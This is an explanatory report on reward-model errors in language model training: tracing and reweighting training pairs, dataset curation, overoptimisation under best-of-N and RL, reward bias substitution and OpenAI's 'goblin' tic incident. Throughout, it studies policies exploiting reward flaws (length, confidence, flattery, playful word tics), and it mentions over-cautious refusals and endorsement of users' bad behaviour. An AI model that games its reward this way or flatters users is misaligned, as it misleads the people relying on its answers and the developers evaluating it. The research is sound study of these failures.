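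The method also found errors in the original labels. People who checked the 100 pairs flagged as most harmful judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. Among 100 random pairs, they judged 13 mislabelled. Part of that difference may arise because pairs with a long preferred answer are mislabelled more often in general, so a random sample of those pairs would have been a fairer comparison. Since 38 of the flagged labels were correct, a developer should check flagged pairs before flipping their labels.

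The validation set largely determines what the method can find. Fifty validation pairs were enough, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. A developer needs examples of an error before tracing it, so influence functions are more useful for explaining a known cluster of errors than for discovering one.

### Turning influence into weights

Patterning uses a related measure to set how much each training pair counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a Gemma 2 9B reward model they had trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs. The table of domains near the start shows this model's errors on RM-Bench.

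They began by sampling 400 slightly different versions of the trained model. To get them, they took noisy training steps away from its weights, with a pull back towards the original so that the versions stayed close. For each version they recorded the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. (The wrong answer is plainer than the right one on Easy pairs and more elaborate on Hard ones.) If the versions that do better on a particular training pair also tend to do better on Hard pairs, then giving that training pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The measure of this is the susceptibility,

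$$\hat\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on split $i$, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on pair $j$ should reduce the loss on split $i$.

The next step runs this calculation backwards. Wang and colleagues chose a target for the three losses, $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$, which raises the loss on Easy and lowers it on Normal and Hard. The pseudo-inverse $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest set of changes in weight that should produce this result, and each pair's new weight is

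$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j.$$

A pair with a weight of 2 counts twice. About 5% of pairs got a negative weight. For these, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted pairs, starting from the same language model.

The theory covers only small changes in weight, and these were large. Wang and colleagues used the formula for the direction of the change and found a suitable target and strength $\alpha$ by trial and error. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips.

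### Removing errors or moving them

Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy pairs. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 66.9% to 66.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried a finer target that set the three losses separately for each of five domains. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

| Domain | Coarse target: Easy | Normal | Hard | Fine target: Easy | Normal | Hard |
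|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +1.1 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +4.5 | +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Maths | −11.4 | −2.2 | +13.7 | −17.2 | −1.8 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests, to refuse | −6.3 | +0.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Harmless requests, to answer | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +1.0 | +9.8 |
| Overall | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |

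Removing the style bias inevitably introduces some errors while fixing others, because the bias had also produced correct rankings on Easy pairs. If the repair had removed only the effect of style, Easy and Hard accuracy would both have moved to the Normal level of 70.6%. Overall accuracy would then have risen by 3.7 points, roughly the most that a pure style repair could gain on this benchmark.

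The coarse target produced none of that gain overall, but its effect differed greatly between domains. In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared and average accuracy rose by 4 points, so the repair removed errors there. In maths, it moved errors without removing them. It had no effect in code, although the original model was 44 points less accurate there on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. Average accuracy on harmless requests fell by nearly 16 points, which cancelled the improvement in chat.

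The fine target raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, while the coarse target lowered it by 1.4. The targets came from RM-Bench, so the errors seem to have moved to places the fine target didn't cover. RewardBench 2 wasn't a fully independent check either, because Wang and colleagues had consulted it when they chose their settings.

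The weights do more than penalize length. Under the coarse target, a pair's weight had a correlation of −0.23 with how much longer its preferred answer was, so length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in weights. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based on length alone, with about the same overall spread. Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, which reversed the bias instead of removing it, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. But Wang and colleagues tested only one strength, and a gentler length penalty might have done much better.

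### A side effect traced to 2,112 pairs

On the harmless requests, the right response is usually a full answer and the wrong one a short refusal, so training that discourages length should hurt performance on them. To find the source of the collapse on these requests, Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was more than twice as long. There were 2,112 such pairs, under 3% of the data. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and patterning had swapped the labels of 27% of them.

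To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and trained again. The loss on Easy harmless requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the loss on Normal ones from 16.8 to 4.5. Hard pairs still improved by 14.6 points. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset that includes harmless prompts written to sound alarming.

This is good evidence that a small, describable group of pairs can control a cluster of errors. However, the reweighting created that cluster, and natural errors may not trace back to such a group.

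### The same weights in other models

If a bias came from the data alone, weights computed for one model should repair any model trained on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues applied the coarse weights computed for Gemma 2 9B to the 2B and 27B Gemma models. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in the 2B model and 13.6 points in the 27B model, while Easy accuracy fell by 17.7 and 16.0 points, respectively.

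In Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by only 2.8 points and Easy accuracy fell by 2.1. Llama had learned nearly the same bias from the same training data, with a gap of 40 points between Easy and Hard, compared with 45 for Gemma 2 9B. The two families therefore seem to have learned it from different pairs in that data, or in ways that respond differently to reweighting, though the models' training settings also differed. A developer can save computing power by tracing errors in a small model of the same family, but the result may not hold for another family.

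### Broad curation

Researchers can also build a larger, cleaner dataset instead of adjusting a fixed set of preference pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, people checked labels using search engines, code execution and language models. A reward model trained on the data so far was then tested on these human-checked pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, the procedure retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for language models to label. For pairs the model got right, the procedure retrieved fewer the more confident the model was. This loop ran eight times and produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions without human help.

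The retrieval step needs only a measure of similarity between prompts, so it targets clusters of errors without anyone having to name them. The table compares RM-Bench accuracy after curation with the results of reweighting.

| Base model | Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75,000 earlier Skywork pairs | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same pairs with Gemma's weights | 84.2% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
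| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million curated pairs | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same, plus discarded pairs with labels swapped | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26 million curated pairs | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million curated pairs | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |

Curation raised accuracy on all three splits, so it removed errors that reweighting could only move. The large rise on Normal pairs, where style favours neither answer, suggests the model became much better at judging content. Part of the gain on Hard pairs may therefore come from wider content margins rather than a smaller style bonus.

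The base model also matters. With the same 26 million pairs, Hard accuracy ranged from 54.8% to 86.5% across base models. Size explains part of this range, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B differ by 16 points despite being about the same size.

Label quality mattered more than quantity. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the small starting set. In a comparison of labeling methods, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when labelers had a written guideline for each pair, and 3.2 points when they had the full set of checking tools. Swapping the labels on discarded pairs also helped, which suggests that many of the original labels were plainly wrong and not just close calls.

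Liu and colleagues did not test whether choosing pairs that resembled the model's errors helped. Their adaptive retrieval ablation measures the benefit of showing human-labelled examples to the language models that do the labelling, which was 0.9 points. A comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen pairs would have given better evidence on whether errors cluster.

Curation left one cluster of errors largely in place. Even the best of these models fails about a third of the precise instructions in *RewardBench 2*, and the swapped pairs improved that by less than two points. General data seems to fix this weakness only slowly. A program can check many of these instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, so a developer could easily produce correctly labelled pairs for them.

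### Choosing which pairs to label

Labels cost money, so researchers have long tried to choose the most informative pairs, usually those on which the model is least certain. This is called active learning. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed:

- *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* concerns models that judge each step of a maths solution. This 2025 paper reports that uncertainty-based selection matched training on all the data with half the annotation budget, and beat random selection by 3.3% at that budget.
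- *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new rule for selecting uncertain pairs consistently improved on existing methods, both in reward model accuracy and in best-of-N.
- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) covers simulated control tasks. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection.
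- Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent advantage over random selection at the same label budget, although each round of selection and training took 20 times as long.

Oh and colleagues studied online DPO, which trains a policy directly on preferences between its own answers, without a separate reward model. Active selection did help in one case, by preventing the large loss of general ability that a small Gemma model sometimes suffered when trained on random pairs. They tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

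Using uncertainty to find reward model errors has worked most clearly on a task where each step is either right or wrong. In ordinary preference data, uncertainty may only reflect disagreement between people. It is also a poor way to find attribute biases, since a reward model can be confidently wrong about a long answer. Pathmanathan and Huang instead built their corrected failures from the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss.

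None of these comparisons includes pairs chosen to counter an identified error. The closest is the fine-tuning test in *RewardExplainer*, where targeted pairs worked better than the same number of ordinary pairs, mainly in the weaker reward models. The test did not account for the effort of designing the targeted pairs.

### Labels on fresh answers

A developer can also choose which policy writes the answers. In the usual offline approach, people label answers from the policy as it was before training, and the labels become less relevant as the policy changes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared this with labeling the current policy's answers. Their full method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons and chose answers the reward model was uncertain about. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an offline policy trained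 on 200,000.

This tenfold saving comes from combining fresh answers, uncertainty-based selection and a change to how the policy learns, so it doesn't measure the effect of fresh answers alone. A larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels and also judged the final policies, so any error in its preferences counted as correct. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that figure is an extrapolation.

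Two other methods try to get some of the benefit without new human labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old pairs whose answers the current policy is likely to write, and reports higher accuracy on that policy's answers. This can work only if the old data contain such answers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on fresh answers, sorted into good and bad by the reward model's own scores. This could sharpen distinctions the model already makes, but it would probably also reinforce its confident errors.

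### Matching the data to the errors

Targeted collection is most valuable when the attribute is rare. If only 3% of random pairs differ in whether they contain an uncited quotation, only about 30 of 1,000 random pairs could give the model direct evidence about such quotations, whereas all 1,000 could with targeted collection. Length differs in nearly every pair, so random collection already supplies plenty of examples. For length, the developer gains more from correcting labels, or from adding pairs in which the shorter answer is better while keeping enough in which the longer one is.

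When errors share no describable feature, developers cannot choose training pairs that target them. More careful labels, a stronger base model and labels on the current policy's answers are then better options. These also help with clustered errors, as the Skywork results show, but they cost far more than a few hundred well-chosen pairs.

A developer who isn't sure which case applies can train one copy of the reward model with 1,000 extra pairs from the suspected cluster and another with 1,000 extra random pairs, then compare their error rates inside and outside the cluster. If the first copy improves more inside the cluster and gets no worse outside it, more pairs of that kind are worth buying. If the two copies improve equally, the cluster's name probably doesn't describe what causes the errors. If the first copy's errors fall inside the cluster but rise by as much outside it, the new pairs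 haven't reduced the total number of errors.

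## What optimisation does to each kind of error

Error rates, inside or outside a cluster, are measured on fixed sets of answers. During training, the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, and the resulting damage depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. Two reward models can each misrank a quarter of all pairs, yet stronger selection with one keeps improving the selected answers, while with the other it eventually makes them worse than average.

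### Three kinds of error under best-of-N

Suppose that an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves, with variance 1 for quality and $s^2$ for the error. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, so the highest of $N$ scores is on average $m_N\sqrt{1+s^2}$ above the mean. Only a share $1/(1+s^2)$ of that lead reflects quality, and the rest is a lucky error. The expected gain in quality is therefore

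$$m_N\sqrt{1+s^2}\times\frac{1}{1+s^2} = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

Choosing the best of $N = 16$ answers with a perfect reward model would raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations. With $s = 1$, the reward model misranks 25% of random pairs (in general, $\arctan(s)/\pi$), but best-of-16 still gains 1.25. Scattered errors of this kind reduce the gain by a fixed fraction, and drawing more answers always helps. Averaging several reward models lowers $s$ to the extent that their errors are independent.

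Two other invented reward models show how much the kind of error matters. One scores quality perfectly, except that a random 1% of answers receive 10 undeserved points. The other also scores quality perfectly, but adds the answer's length, in standard deviations from the average. Length is unrelated to quality at typical lengths, but unusually short or long answers are worse by 0.4 times the square of that distance. The table gives the gain in quality over an average answer.

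| | Perfect scores | Scattered noise | Rare glitches | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on random pairs | 0% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Gain with N = 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| N = 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.51 | 0.77 |
| N = 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| N = 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| N = 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 2.50 | −0.06 |

The reward model with rare glitches has by far the lowest error rate of the three flawed models, but it does worse than the noisy one once $N$ reaches 100, because 63% of draws of 100 answers contain at least one glitched answer. The length-biased model has the same error rate as the noisy one. Its gain peaks at around 16 answers and disappears by 10,000, when the chosen answer is on average 2.7 standard deviations longer than usual.

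Under best-of-N, a bias becomes more harmful than noise because it pushes the answers to every prompt in the same direction, and most features become undesirable if they go far enough. Being able to name the bias doesn't in itself make it more harmful, since the last column would be identical to the noise column if length never affected quality.

### Heavy tails

The derivation assumed that very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and producing answers no better than that model's.

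For example, a policy could add 10 to its average reward by giving an answer with an error of one million once in every 100,000 prompts. If errors are heavy-tailed, such answers were not extremely rare before optimisation, so making them slightly more common adds almost no KL penalty. The policy's other answers stay the same. But if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

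The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35, about the same as from choosing the best of 1.7 million answers. These results are reassuring about scattered errors, but Kwa and colleagues tested only two reward models and expect that errors in practice are not independent of quality.

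### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that more optimisation can lower quality, which would never happen if reward model errors were all independent Gaussian noise. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons it had labelled, then optimised policies against these smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

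With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The length-bias column above has much the same shape because the gain from quality grows with $m_N$, the harm from length grows with $m_N^2$, and $m_N$ itself grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

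Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate two ways a reward model can fail. In one, longer answers are better throughout the training data, but the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In the other, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to reward length, even though making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues think the first kind of failure, in which answers leave the range of the training data, causes most of the decline. The curves alone can't confirm this, because heavy-tailed noise could also produce a decline.

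Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores held up better under optimisation. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model $k$ times during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score but doesn't change $\alpha$, which reflects the loss to ordinary noise. Fresh labels would therefore help most with errors that appear as the policy drifts.

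*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also considers the amount of training data. It finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Taken literally, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that gain by only about 40%. The trend persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was looser. This is consistent with Aouad and colleagues' interpretation that optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws with noisy feedback. But the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the answers couldn't drift as far as they can in reinforcement learning. Also, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit the data almost equally well.

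Correcting for length, the best-known attribute bias, doesn't necessarily prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

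### Which errors affect a policy in training

Reinforcement learning differs from best-of-N in that what a policy learns from one answer changes the probability of others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for a simple policy with one prompt. Each answer $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$ and a logit $\ell_y$, the number that sets its probability. With $A(z)$ as answer $z$'s score minus the policy's current average, training changes the logit at the rate

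$$\frac{d\ell_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

The sum is the effect of all the other answers, weighted by how similar they are to $y$. If the reward model's errors are scattered, similar answers are about as likely to be overrated as underrated, and much of their effect cancels. If the reward model overrates every long answer, the effects add up and can raise the probability of long answers that the policy rarely gives. One network handles every prompt, so training on one prompt should also favour longer answers to others, although the theorem doesn't cover that case.

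Shang and colleagues classify errors by what they do to this process:

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | The policy may learn to give the bad answer |
| A bad but common answer scores above the policy's average and below the best answer | The policy may stall on the bad answer |
| An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Usually little, unless it is the best answer |
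| An answer the policy almost never gives gets the wrong score | Little |
| A mediocre but common answer scores too low | May speed up training |

The last row is surprising because the error helped. In a simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, the policy moved towards it and stalled there. When the mediocre answer's reward was wrongly lowered to −1, the policy went straight to the best answer.

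A cluster of answers with a high error rate can therefore do little harm if the policy rarely writes such answers or if they score below the policy's average. This protection may not last through a long training run, because the theorem covers rare answers only if their initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

Shang and colleagues turned the classification into a new accuracy measure, which ignores a misranking if the worse answers all score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the standard of quality. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

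### When repairing one bias shifts another

The evidence so far concerns a fixed reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer removes one bias from the model. Attributes such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated, so a policy that can no longer earn reward through one may turn to another, which the paper calls reward bias substitution.

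They classify a repair by comparing the policy trained with the original reward model and the policy trained with the repaired one:

| Change in quality | No other unwanted attribute changes | Another unwanted attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

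Another category covers repairs whose outcome depends on the audit distribution used to estimate the bias, for example on whether people or a language model labelled it. The right-hand column counts changes in either direction, so even a length repair that also made the policy less flattering would be a "contaminated" success.

Their first theorem concerns what a developer can learn from a fixed audit. Suppose a reward model gives equal weight to length, confidence and quality, and a repair removes length. If the reference policy's answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, training with the repaired model instead of the original changes average quality and confidence by

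$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. If the policy's longer answers tend to be better, the length bonus was raising quality by accident, and removing it lowers quality. If they tend to be worse, removing the bonus helps.

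Both covariances come from the reference policy's own answers, but the audit uses a different set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference policies for which every audit result is identical, yet the same repair leads to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, depending on the policy. Adding questions or attributes to the audit doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true quality of every audited answer.

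The proof depends on the audit's answers coming from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can reweight them to estimate the result of training. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers the reference policy rarely gives.

According to the second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by measuring quality and every unwanted attribute in the outputs of both trained policies. This is close to true by definition, since those measurements define the categories. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of what to measure, but it guarantees nothing about attributes missing from that list.

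Ordinary accuracy can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of random noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the result under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. These correlations are much higher than those in Shang and colleagues' test, which used reward models from different developers. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but together they suggest that accuracy is a better guide when reward models differ mainly in their amount of noise than when they make different kinds of error.

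### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to test for substitution. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found the preference for triple spaces. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four policies with different seeds at each setting.

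| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
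| Share of correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At the higher setting, the policy also got far more trivia questions wrong and became more confident. Training without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence much, so the penalty caused both changes. There was no reliable change in how often the policy agreed with a user who objected.

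A plausible explanation is that phrases expressing doubt take up tokens. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models already penalise hedging, so removing a hedge under a length penalty raises the reward in two ways. This would explain the rise in confidence, but not why accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may have damaged the policy's ability to answer open questions, which would be closer to overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether more of the policy's reward came from confidence.

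The size of the damage is also uncertain. With four seeds, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the higher penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes at the lower penalty could be due to chance. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Training also capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have limited how much longer they grew without a penalty.

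Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar case, in which Miao and colleagues retested a length penalty on three language models with another reward model. The policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the side effect this time was a drift towards over-cautious refusals.

A length penalty could also affect flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who asked whether they had behaved badly. In every case, Reddit users had judged that the person had. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, although no such effect appeared in the GRPO experiment.

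### Published length corrections under selection

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct for length after the reward model has scored a batch of answers. They fit a smooth curve to the scores as a function of length, then subtract the curve's value from each score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(|y|),$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\hat r$ is the fitted curve. This needs no new data or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. It raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with effects ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. The method assumes that pairs with any given two lengths have no average difference in true quality. If longer answers are better on some prompts, the correction removes a real difference along with the bias.

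Lamparth and colleagues retested the correction on five reward models, using each to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers to every prompt. This best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between score and length within prompts rose slightly after the correction, from 0.103 to 0.116. The correction appeared to work only when answers to all prompts were pooled, where the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

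| Reward model | Within-prompt length correlation: before | After | Win rate against the uncorrected model's choices | Maths accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | 50.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
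| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

The correlations and win rates are for AlpacaEval, and the win rates are adjusted for length. In all three Skywork models, the correction turned a mild preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. But on maths problems, it strengthened the preference for long solutions in all four newer models.

The likely cause is that the pooled curve mixes differences between prompts with the effect of length within a prompt. Some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to receive higher or lower scores, regardless of how the reward model scores length within a prompt. Subtracting the curve can therefore easily overcorrect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which are the ones that matter. Most of the resulting changes in quality were small, though AllenAI's model lost 3.6 points on maths.

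The null-space projection from *One Bias After Another* did better in the same test. It weakened the within-prompt correlation in all five models on AlpacaEval and produced win rates of 51.5–54.4% for four of them. But for AllenAI's model, the only one that had favoured shorter answers before the repair, the win rate fell to 46.2%, a larger loss than any from the curve-fitting method.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting, counting the two methods the team had retested. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't measure enough other attributes to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the repair's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's outputs. Many of these repairs may work well, but the published evidence doesn't show whether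 they remove a bias or shift it to another attribute.

### Checking a repair on policy outputs

Developers can't safely repair correlated biases one at a time using a fixed test set. Each repair changes how much the policy gains from the remaining biases, and the size and direction of that change depend on correlations in the policy's own answers. Repairing several biases together leaves the policy fewer others to exploit, but even removing them all on the test distribution may leave them in the policy's answers.

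Best-of-$N$ is the easiest check to run because it needs no training. The developer samples $N$ answers to each prompt and compares the one the original reward model scores highest with the one the repaired model scores highest. The comparison should cover quality, judged independently of the reward models, as well as length, confidence, flattery and formatting. It should use several values of $N$, since the invented length bias still looked helpful at 16 answers. A short reinforcement learning run is a stronger test because it lets the answers drift further.

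If quality falls, the developer can try the repair at half strength. If that improves quality, the full repair went too far. If no strength helps, the attribute was probably carrying useful information about the policy's answers, and the reward model needs better data on when the attribute is deserved. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the check with a second reference policy from a different model family, because a repair can succeed with one and fail with another. The developer should also compare the spread of scores before and after the repair, because a narrower spread strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

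A clean result covers only the attributes the developer measured. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have approved the penalty that lowered the policy's performance on open-ended questions by 15 points.

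## Reports from deployed models, and monitoring during training

Some reward faults become visible only after a policy has learned to exploit them and millions of people have read its answers. AI companies have published accounts of several such cases. They usually refer to "reward signals" instead of reward models, because training often combines several scores and the companies don't always say how they produce each one.

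### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a reward error. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

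The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a cluster. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy came with instructions to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere:

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78.$$

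The instructions could explain part of that. To see whether training contributed, OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning and compared the rewards for those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs on the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unaffected by these words would do so in about half.

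This comparison holds the task fixed but not the rest of the answer. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Replacing only the creature with another word would show whether the signal rewarded the creature itself or the playfulness of the rest of the answer, but OpenAI does not report trying this.

### Why the habit spread

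OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. Some spillover is likely when the same network produces both kinds of answer, unless another part of the reward counteracts it.

The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for this training, so once rewarded outputs contained goblins, later models could learn the word without being rewarded for it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

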